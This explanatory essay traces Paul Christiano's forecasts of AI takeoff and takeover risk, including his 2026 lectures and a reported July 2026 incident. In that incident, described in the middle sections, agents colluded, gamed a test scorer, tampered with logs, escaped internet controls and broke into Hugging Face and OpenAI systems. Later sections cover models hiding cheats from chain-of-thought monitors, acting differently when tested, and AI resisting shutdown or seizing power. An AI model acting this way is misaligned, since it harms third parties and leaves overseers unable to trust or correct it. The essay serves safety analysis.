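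### What a gradual takeoff means

Scaling policies are more likely to work if developers have time to see danger coming, and Christiano had long expected them to have that time. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. His 2021 takeoff estimate used this definition. He expected a slow takeoff mainly because he thought that before anyone built an extremely powerful AI, somebody would build a slightly worse one, which would already be transforming the economy.

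Even a slow takeoff is very fast. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's normal rate. Growth would then have to rise to 100% a year for the economy to double every year. The definition does not depend on when takeoff begins, so someone can expect a takeoff that is both slow and early.

In the interview, Christiano compared his view with that of Shulman, who expected improvements in software alone to drive a very fast takeoff. Christiano guessed that Shulman might give an extreme scenario a 60% chance, while he would give it 20% or 30%. Christiano expected AI and people to complement each other for a while, which would soften the change. He also thought an intelligence explosion might need more chips and electricity, which take longer to produce than code.

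Christiano thought there was a 50% chance that software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If their work doubles the software's efficiency, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If doubling the research effort then at least doubles efficiency again, the process keeps going or accelerates. Otherwise, it slows down.

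Each doubling of effort in machine learning research had yielded roughly a fourfold gain in the past, which looks more than sufficient. But the stock of computers had been growing meanwhile, and each new scale gave researchers new, easy improvements to find. Christiano expected returns to fall much faster on fixed hardware. He acknowledged that Shulman had thought more about this evidence and said that perhaps he should defer to Shulman more.

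Christiano thought the economic effects of AI could still arrive fairly abruptly, because the gap between one generation of models and the next might be larger than the gap between chimpanzees and people. He also thought that once AI could do literally all human intellectual work, AI capable of building a Dyson sphere might be only weeks or months away. Calling his earlier view "gradual" therefore exaggerates how much he changed his position when he argued for rapid acceleration in 2026.

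### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano's expectations about takeoff are hard to test in advance. Yudkowsky said a four-year doubling of the economy was much more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he recognized that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the end of the world.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a mathematical question they could settle sooner, which Christiano recorded in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a six-problem contest for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

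In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level results. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the contest's organisers certified Google DeepMind's result, while OpenAI, which had not entered, evaluated its own model. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both systems scored 35 out of 42 and failed only on problem 6. OpenAI said, in a statement Willison quoted, that three former medallists had to agree on each score.

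In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had explained before the contest how he would judge the bet. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but the system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems. A later commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

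A standard way to score the bet is to compare the probabilities that each man gave to what happened. If an observer trusted both equally beforehand and took Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, the possible results would be:

| Outcome | Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | New weights, Yudkowsky to Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 16% | 8% | 67 to 33 |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 48 to 52 |

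The result favors Yudkowsky only slightly, because he also thought gold was unlikely. One commenter thought even this was too large an update, since neither man had put much work into the question, and Christiano basically agreed that updating this much was unreasonable as a general rule. He also believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the probability above 16%. The result therefore supports their ordinary optimism at least as much as it supports anything distinctive in Yudkowsky's theory.

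Christiano had also announced how a gold medal would change his own views. His chance of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change implies that he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that was not:

(50 ÷ 50) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) ≈ 2.3

These are updates he planned in 2022, not his estimates for 2025. By October 2023, nearly two years before the medals, he already gave a 40% chance of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere by 2040. He also warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in automated proofs.

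In a comment before the contest, he explained why he had set the odds so low. He had at first thought gold by 2025 was out of the question, then raised his estimate within the week, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He thought people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and that this bias and a wish to be consistent had kept his final figure too low. But he also said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so the bias was not the main explanation.

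The systems' method was arguably more surprising than their medals. Christiano had mostly worried that a specialised theorem prover would get lucky in a year with a low threshold. In the statement that Willison quoted, OpenAI credits general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while the model works on a problem. That also looks more like what the critic of Christiano's agent argument had expected.

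The results also depended on the choice of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With a slightly different set, the same systems could have missed gold, or had a better chance to show something new. Christiano had given a low estimate for the hardest problem, and neither company's system solved it that year.

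### The years in government

In April 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to evaluate advanced AI, named Christiano its head of AI safety. He published little while in government, which leaves a gap in the record of his views at a time when AI was improving quickly. His comment about the Olympiad is an exception, but it concerns the terms of one bet and does not update his estimates of takeover.

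For this reason, it is hard to date any change between the 2023 figures and those of autumn 2026, or to attribute it to a particular model or experiment. Christiano may have changed his mind gradually over those years or suddenly near the end of them. His published figures may also no longer have described his views when he took the job, since he had already told Patel that the 40% for 2040 was out of date.

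## Reward-seeking agents as the main route to takeover in 2026

Christiano returned to the subject of takeover in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In a short statement, he gave two reasons why people might soon lose control of AI. One was that AI could automate AI research and speed it up enormously. The other was the way companies train their agents, which he explained in more detail on 9 November in the first of his three Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto.

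He wrote in the statement that companies use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as possible. This could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover their tracks, in pursuit of goals "correlated with reward". He said this had long seemed possible in theory, and that recent incidents suggested it was more than theoretical.

### How a score could lead to a takeover

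Suppose a company trains an agent on thousands of programming jobs and scores each one with an automated test. Extra computing time lets the agent try more solutions, so training strengthens any behavior that gets it more time. If a checker gives no points for work that breaks the rules, training also strengthens rule-breaking that the checker misses. If a supervisor can stop a job or lower its score afterwards, the agent scores better when the supervisor can't. The agent may therefore seek power and secrecy because they raise its score, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. According to Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), a Polish article on the lecture, Christiano's scenario requires only that a machine have a goal, not that it hate people.

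The agent may learn to pursue something that usually accompanies a high score in training, such as passing tests, a log without errors or a satisfied supervisor, rather than the reward itself. A deployed agent usually receives no more reward, so one that wanted only reward might have no reason to cheat. An agent that wants its tests to pass would still have a reason, and nobody could have told the two agents apart by their training scores.

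When developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, according to a summary of Christiano's argument by 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the text of the lectures. His 2023 talk had already described a system that fakes its work only when nobody is likely to notice.

A penalty can even make concealment more valuable. In an invented example, a job is impossible, so honest work earns 0. A cheat earns 1 if nobody notices and −9 if somebody does. If *p* is the chance that somebody notices, cheating earns (1 − *p*) − 9*p* on average:

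clumsy cheat, *p* = 0.30: 0.70 − 2.70 = −2.0

careful cheat, *p* = 0.05: 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5

Without the penalty, these two cheats would get rewards of 0.70 and 0.95, so being careful would increase the agent's reward by only 0.25. The penalty raises that gain tenfold, to 2.5. It works if the agent never finds a cheat that is hard enough to notice, because honest work then gets more reward. If the agent does find one, training reinforces that cheat.

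### The Hugging Face incident

Christiano's main example is a July 2026 incident that began while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

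*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why.

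About 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to work in isolation. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, said that the agents developed a cheat for every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs in the process. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF).

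At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, the investigators came to a different conclusion, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*). Spider's Web compares reward hacking to a pupil getting hold of the answers to a test, but on the investigators' reading, these agents could already cheat and attacked Hugging Face to find out how cheating was detected.

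The agents had some reason to worry about this. The ExploitGym instructions warned that a solution would fail if it did not use the intended flaw. But the investigators estimated that 30–40% of the programs could not be exploited through that flaw, so an agent that kept to the rules on those tasks would fail. The agents broke into another company's systems to learn about a check on how they reached their answers. One reader of the report pointed out that ExploitGym's published code includes such a check, but that OpenAI may have been running a version without it.

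Christiano's mechanism explains this behaviour well. The agents had the right answers but still tried to influence whatever decided the score. They did this in an evaluation, which ordinarily measures a model without training it further, so they probably had no actual reward to gain and were pursuing something that had correlated with reward in training.

OpenAI's own findings also point to training. CyberScoop's news report on them, *OpenAI*, says that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

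The design of the test may have contributed a lot too. It instructed agents to hack and gave many of them tasks they could not solve honestly, and all or nearly all of the agents involved in the attack had started on those tasks. The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, so they could not find out whether it would have behaved the same way on a fairer test.

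Simple reward-seeking also fails to explain why some agents took risks for others. Some of these agents were near the end of their budgets or believed they had already spoiled their own attempts, and other agents urged them to take risks for the group. Having little to lose explains why an agent would accept a risk, but not why it would do so for others. The models may have learned to cooperate from human writing, or from training in which agents worked together. The phrase "goals correlated with reward" could cover a goal such as helping the group succeed, but it is so broad that hardly any misbehaviour by a trained agent would be evidence against an explanation based on it.

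### How close it came to a takeover attempt

According to the 80,000 Hours summary, Christiano claims that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper article, gives a fuller version of his account. In his telling, the models soon found that they could do better by breaking the rules. When they realised that they would score badly if the checkers discovered this, they began to hide what they had done, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Less than a week later, they effectively controlled part of OpenAI's internal systems and had secured high scores.

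Christiano then asked what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way. He thought they might come to see people as the main obstacle to their goals, and would prefer people to be distracted and dependent on compromised systems. He imagined them taking over one company, then spreading through the internet to other organisations and winning some people over.

| Stage | July 2026 | A later takeover |
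|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Agents cheat on a hacking test | Much more capable agents cheat on many kinds of work |
| Concealment | They try to deceive an automated scorer | They also deceive people, whom they treat as obstacles |
| Spread | They break into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's systems | They take over a company, then other organisations, with some human help |
| Result | High scores on one test | Lasting control that people cannot reverse |

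The investigators' findings support the first row of this comparison better than the second. They found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. The agents altered records mainly to get past the automated scorer. In his lecture, Christiano described the current situation as "an escalating conflict" with the AI systems people build, but most of the agents in July seem to have hardly considered humans.

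If a person had decided the scores, the same reasoning might have led the agents to study and deceive that person. But some agents seem to have treated people differently from programs. One that had played a central part in the break-in vetoed a plan to trick people into helping. Another recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. These are only two cases among about 1,200 agents, and the 500 that did not attack Hugging Face may have had other reasons, such as running out of budget. Still, the two cases make it less certain that agents willing to deceive a scoring program would deceive a human supervisor as readily.

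The investigation covers less of the last two rows. It focused on 7–13 July and largely on the attack on Hugging Face, and some readers complained that it did not examine other occasions when agents had compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. Christiano's story ends with the agents controlling the systems that evaluated them, so the investigators' judgement about motive is strong evidence about the middle of his story but weaker evidence about the end.

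At an October press briefing, Christiano said that incidents like this had caused only "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit. He thought the harm might become irreversible with very powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks. Going from compromising a company to taking over the world would be a much larger step than anything that happened in July.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, suspected many people would not believe in this step. He accepts it because of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as power. If a task is hard enough, the best way to succeed is to take over the grading, and an AI that has done this may need more power to keep people from taking it back.

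But Mowshowitz also listed ways in which such an incident could end well. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or decide that continuing was too risky. People might also notice while they could still reverse the damage. Losing interest is a serious possibility for agents like those in July, whose aim seems to have been to pass one test. Such an agent has little reason to seek more control once its pass is secure. It becomes dangerous if it expects somebody to check the result later, or if it wants every future result to be good too.

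Others doubt the outcome more generally. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* contrasts Christiano's warning with an earlier remark by Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who sees no credible way for humanity to go extinct in the near future, but who does think AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse. His remark does not directly contradict Christiano, since a takeover need not kill everyone, but someone who doubts extinction will probably doubt a takeover too.

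### Why people might not be able to shut it down

On 10 November, in his second lecture, Christiano argued that AI systems trying to overpower people might soon succeed. If progress since 2018 is any guide, he said, within four years there could be billions of AI systems that do everything better than the best humans and think far faster. BetaKit reported that he expected such systems to be dangerous in four areas: cyberattacks, manipulating people, new weapons, and controlling robots and infrastructure. An AI could gain power through any of these, so people cannot rely on blocking just one.

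Christiano doubts that people could switch the machines off, and Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports two of his reasons. An AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. It could also create confusion. "It's going to be very unclear what is happening," Christiano said. If a government took drastic action against an AI, an ordinary person might not know whether AI had caused the crisis or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it.

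Christiano had already mentioned the idea of human allies to Patel in 2023. His 2019 reply to Shulman had assumed that people would lose before any robot army was able to beat a united humanity. The lecture also explains why humanity might not be united.

The aftermath of the July incident gives this some support. Nobody appears to have been trying to mislead the public, yet early press reports gave a motive that investigators later rejected. They needed several days inside the company and about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided. A government facing a hostile and more capable AI would have to decide much faster, with worse access, while somebody tried to deceive it.

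Theft would make a shutdown harder still, because shutting down the original would not shut down a copy in another country. Christiano told Patel in a second interview that if a company built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen. In his account of the same interview, Mowshowitz adds that a company might not be able to afford to undo a serious compromise of its own systems.

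Competition was the main obstacle to a shutdown in Christiano's earlier accounts. He still worries about competition, but he now also describes a shutdown that could fail even after a government has decided to carry it out.

### Why he calls the fixes partial

In the first lecture, Christiano called the available fixes "promising but partial" and said people might need to slow or stop development along its current path. Antena 3 reports that he named two methods for controlling advanced AI that nobody has yet shown to be effective: using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and monitoring the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

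OpenAI's plan of action in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes monitoring of this kind, along with tighter security and changes to training. OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. But the agents were running inside the company with weaker safeguards, and Christiano is particularly worried about what happens there as AI takes over more of the research.

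Penalties can also undermine monitoring, since an agent that loses points for mentioning a cheat in its reasoning can learn not to mention it. In a discussion of the July investigation, one commenter suggested a separate stage of training that rewards only clear reasoning, whether or not the task succeeds. The agent would gain nothing in that stage by hiding a cheat. This might keep cheats visible in the agent's reasoning for longer, but the agent would still have an incentive to cheat in the rest of training.

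There was also far too much evidence for people to read, so the investigators had to use AI to analyse the agents' records, mostly a model that had played a small part in the incident. They acknowledged that the analysis agents were much less reliable than human researchers and had worse judgement, SC Magazine UK reports. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated how worrying the action was. The investigators caught the problem and had no specific evidence that either agent had misled them on purpose, but the case is an early example of the difficulty with AI checkers that Christiano had described in 2019.

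Behavioural tests have a similar weakness. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in his third lecture that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. In 2023, he had told Patel that developers could check whether a model can tell tests from real cases, but that this would work only up to some level of ability. That limit is closer now that systems can recognise tests.

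Christiano is not much more hopeful about his own contributions. He told reporters in October that RLHF was extremely difficult to scale and "will probably break down at some point". He put the Alignment Research Center's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks alternatives such as better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

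Several unreliable methods could still add up to a good chance. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, and one success were enough, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

But these approaches are probably not independent. Supervision by weaker models, monitoring of reasoning and better graders all depend on recognising bad behaviour, so an AI that can evade one may be able to evade all three. If they always failed together, the combined chance would stay at 40%. It therefore makes sense for the Alignment Research Center to work on a different kind of method, even one with a low chance of success.

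### Whether the mechanism is new

Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to one he might have described in 2016. Much of the record supports this. Christiano wrote in September that the danger had long seemed possible in theory. In 2019 he discussed systems that tamper with cameras, and in his 2021 story machines seize the sensors so that the reports stay good. The July incident also resembles the coding example in his February 2023 talk, in which a system guesses how people will test its work and falsifies the logs.

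The role of influence seems to have changed since 2019. In Part II of the 2019 essay, influence is the system's goal and a high score is a means to it. In the 2026 account, the system learns to pursue a score, or something close to it, and seeks influence because people could otherwise take the score away. The measured goals of Part I now produce the power-seeking systems of Part II, which no longer have to appear by accident.

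This is an inference from comparing the texts, and the change began before 2026. In the February 2023 talk, Christiano had already begun to join the two halves, but he gave equal attention to deceptive alignment. His September 2026 statement mentions only goals correlated with reward. The statement is short, so he may have left out hidden unrelated goals while still taking them just as seriously. He also had a practical reason to put reward-seeking first, because he could now point to an incident.

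Mowshowitz's comparison with 2016 leaves out one of Christiano's expectations that failed. In July 2023, Christiano thought language-model agents could become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. Three years later, agents carried out a large and elaborate reward hack when AI could not yet do all the work of AI researchers. His argument had been about agents that choose each step by predicting what a person would approve of, but the agents he described in September 2026 had learned to get as much reward as possible, much as his critic had expected. The failure is therefore mainly evidence against his forecast of what companies would build, and is little evidence of whether the safer design would have worked.

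The newer account explains better than the 2019 essay why training would produce systems that seek influence. When he wrote the essay, Christiano did not know how often this would happen by chance. In the newer account, training itself creates the pressure, because developers deliberately reward high scores and power often helps a system get them.

But the account also leaves open whether a preference for what can be measured carries over from short training tasks to much longer ones, a question Christiano called wide open in 2019. The July agents kept up their effort for days over a test that would soon have ended anyway, whereas a system that takes over a country to protect its score would have to care about that score for years.

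## The estimates of September to November 2026

On 9 September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and published new probabilities of catastrophe in a statement about joining. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a model's release. Christiano wrote that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, but he did not think that it or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable.

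### The September figures

Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. Both are all-things-considered estimates, like his main figures from April 2023. The sentence with the numbers uses only the word "risk", but the statement is about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and Gizmodo took the numbers to refer to that, according to Infobae.

The 15% includes the 4%. Let *x* be the yearly risk in the second and third years, provided that nothing has gone wrong before then:

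0.96 × (1 − *x*)² = 0.85, so *x* is about 0.06

This is an average, and 3% in the second year followed by 9% in the third would fit just as well. In either case the danger is greater after the first year, which makes sense if AI may take several years to automate its own development.

Christiano offered the numbers as a rough indication of how big he thought the problem was, and said they were not based on a model. In 2023, he had warned that his answers could vary by about a third in either direction from day to day, which would put his three-year figure between 10% and 20%.

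The next day, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) said Christiano had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually "and be made safe". He had expected a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky did, but he was hardly confident that people would make AI safe, since in 2023 he gave AI takeover a 22% chance. Semafor also reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, considered 10% a not unreasonable estimate of the risk of human extinction. That number isn't comparable with Christiano's, since people could lose control to AI and survive.

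### What he claimed in November

Christiano opened his first Hinton Lecture on 9 November by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He said he would not put a number on it because nobody has a quantitative model of such an event or a set of similar past events to count, so any figure is one person's opinion. But he said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real probability was much lower because people would not do this, though he thought it would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

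The text of the lecture gives no deadline for the coin flip. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, a report from Toronto, places it within the next three years. This is a natural reading because the lecture began with that period, but Christiano may have meant a takeover at any time. Introducing the published text, Wiblin says the risk is perhaps as high as 50% without significant additional precautions. That condition is looser than Christiano's, because a company could meet it while keeping all its current precautions.

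Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The subtitle of Wells's report attributes a stronger claim to him, that AI will probably kill most of us. The most likely cause of death can still be unlikely. If someone had a 30% chance of dying because of AI, a 25% chance of dying of cancer and smaller chances of everything else, AI would be the most likely cause, but the person would probably die of something else.

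However, the remark implies a high number. Cancer kills roughly a quarter of people in rich countries, so for AI to outrank it, the lifetime risk of dying because of AI would have to exceed about 25%. In April 2023, Christiano gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI, including deaths in wars started by people. He may not have worked through this arithmetic before making the remark to an audience.

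On a podcast published on 16 November, a week after the first lecture, Patel asked Christiano how likely a takeover was within the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed, without precautions that significantly slowed them. The 10% figure therefore seems to assume that developers take some precautions, as the September figures do.

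Christiano was choosing between two rough sizes of risk, 1% and 10%, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, treated his answer as a fairly definite estimate. His September estimate of 4% is proportionally closer to 10% (2.5 times as large) than to 1% (a quarter as large), so he could have given this answer without changing his estimate. If he did mean about 10%, his one-year estimate had more than doubled in ten weeks.

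Patel's summary of the interview also contains a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The transcript largely supports this. Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory, if nobody slows down, and he had just described AI systems that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. But this is the probability that such systems exist. For a takeover to follow, they would also have to try, and people would have to fail to stop them. If that happened in half of the cases, for example, the chance of takeover within the year would be

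1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 17%

This fits his remark that the risk at full speed is significantly more than 10%.

### Why he expects AI to speed up

Christiano told Patel that the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting AI to move much more slowly than it did. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he said AI was already far ahead of his predictions a year earlier, before the latest evidence. His warning for the next few years depends on AI speeding up further.

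The mechanism is the feedback loop he had discussed with Patel in 2023, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems better. The loop could still slow if the easy improvements run out, or if too many AI researchers have to share the chips they test their ideas on.

In 2023, Christiano thought it about as likely as not that software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, he wrote that the evidence was still very uncertain but suggested that the loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles.

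An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose a company now needs six months to make a year's worth of progress, measured at its old pace. The time it needs for ten years' worth depends on whether each further step is quicker or slower than the one before:

| Each further year's worth of progress takes | Time for ten years' worth |
|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 12 months |
| Four fifths as long | 27 months |
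| Equally long | 5 years |
| 1.2 times as long | 13 years |

In every row, the company starts at twice its old pace, so no one can tell from a single measurement of that pace which row applies. Christiano told Patel that people could get ten years of AI progress in one year, which would require something like the first row.

He had gone further in September. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months, and his own guess ranged from several months to several years. If the feedback loop of AI improving AI then proved strong enough, he wrote, the next six months could bring more algorithmic progress than all the years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, so progress would have to be about eighteen times as fast as its average since then. He believed the result would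 be superintelligent AI.

### What moved him in the autumn

Two developments changed Christiano's mind about how soon this could happen. One was how well AI systems performed on research problems in mathematics and computer science. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. According to BetaKit (2026), he argued in his second lecture that AI's advances in mathematics in October had surpassed those of the previous decade. He called this an extremely alarming warning shot for many people and asked what would happen if AI made similar advances in machine learning.

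He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, though companies are also trying much harder to automate it. The need for computing power seems the bigger difference. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so an AI system can attempt thousands of proofs and learn from the failures, but a new way of training a large model may need weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works. The October results are therefore stronger evidence that AI can have good research ideas than evidence that a company could test them ten times as fast.

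Christiano also cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark that uses freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. The share of these jobs that AI did acceptably had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year, Infobae reports.

According to Infobae, he said in the same lecture that two months earlier he had thought sustained acceleration was a 50% possibility, and that he now put it at around two thirds, on low-confidence data. Moving from even odds to two to one implies that he thought the new evidence was twice as likely if acceleration would last as if it would not. This is a moderate update. If his one-year risk rose in the same proportion, it would go from 4% to about 5%:

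4% × (67 ÷ 50) ≈ 5%

To reach 10%, he would also have had to change his mind about something else, such as how soon the acceleration would produce dangerous systems.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The other development was a report on Anthropic that METR published four days before the lectures. Christiano said that this report and Anthropic's own reporting were his main update of the last few days. METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they had access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen people.

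They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, according to conclusions quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

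The result depends on how one analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also thought that Anthropic's own growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal.

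METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and guessed that its share was about 80%. If that share applies to the extra pace, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, so AI itself would have sped up its research by about two thirds:

2.0 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

Individual researchers reported far larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for a previous model a few months earlier. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, but one would also expect a large gap between personal productivity and overall progress if researchers were waiting for chips or running out of easy improvements.

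Christiano answered that the measured doubling already includes both effects. This is a good reply to the claim that they make acceleration impossible, but it is weaker evidence that acceleration will continue, because the obstacles may grow as the work speeds up. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would block further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

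Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

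METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Low present risk is compatible with Christiano's estimates, which mainly concern systems that nobody has built yet.

### Doubts about the acceleration

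In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, describes two criticisms of the METR assessment. Some sceptics said it lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions. Others attributed Anthropic's progress to spending on computing power, which was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

METR had partly addressed the criticism about spending. It was confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. But companies also use chips to test ideas and to run the AI systems that help their researchers. Extra spending on these uses could speed up progress without a self-sustaining loop, and progress would slow again when the spending slowed.

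Ball also thinks that people confuse different kinds of recursion. In what he calls weak recursion, a technology is a key input into producing more of itself, and companies have long used AI to improve AI in this way. In a stronger kind, AI controls the development of its successors with little or no human oversight, which he considers a bad idea but a relatively narrow danger. METR's findings so far mostly fit the weak kind, because Anthropic's researchers remained in control and most of the speedup came from AI assistance, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Christiano's argument requires weak recursion to lead quickly to the stronger kind, which need not exist today.

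Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. One possible reason is that Anthropic had not released the models behind the speedup, so customers were not yet paying for them. METR also acknowledged that its main index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check. A system can improve quickly at such tasks while becoming only slightly more useful in an ordinary office.

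How much the METR assessment should change anyone's mind also depends on what they expected beforehand. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz had already expected something like METR's result and changed his estimates only a little.

Informed people still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Christiano's one-in-three estimate for superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down, is higher than Erdil's estimate for a period twice as long, although Erdil's may allow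 for a slowdown. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability is high enough for society to need a real plan.

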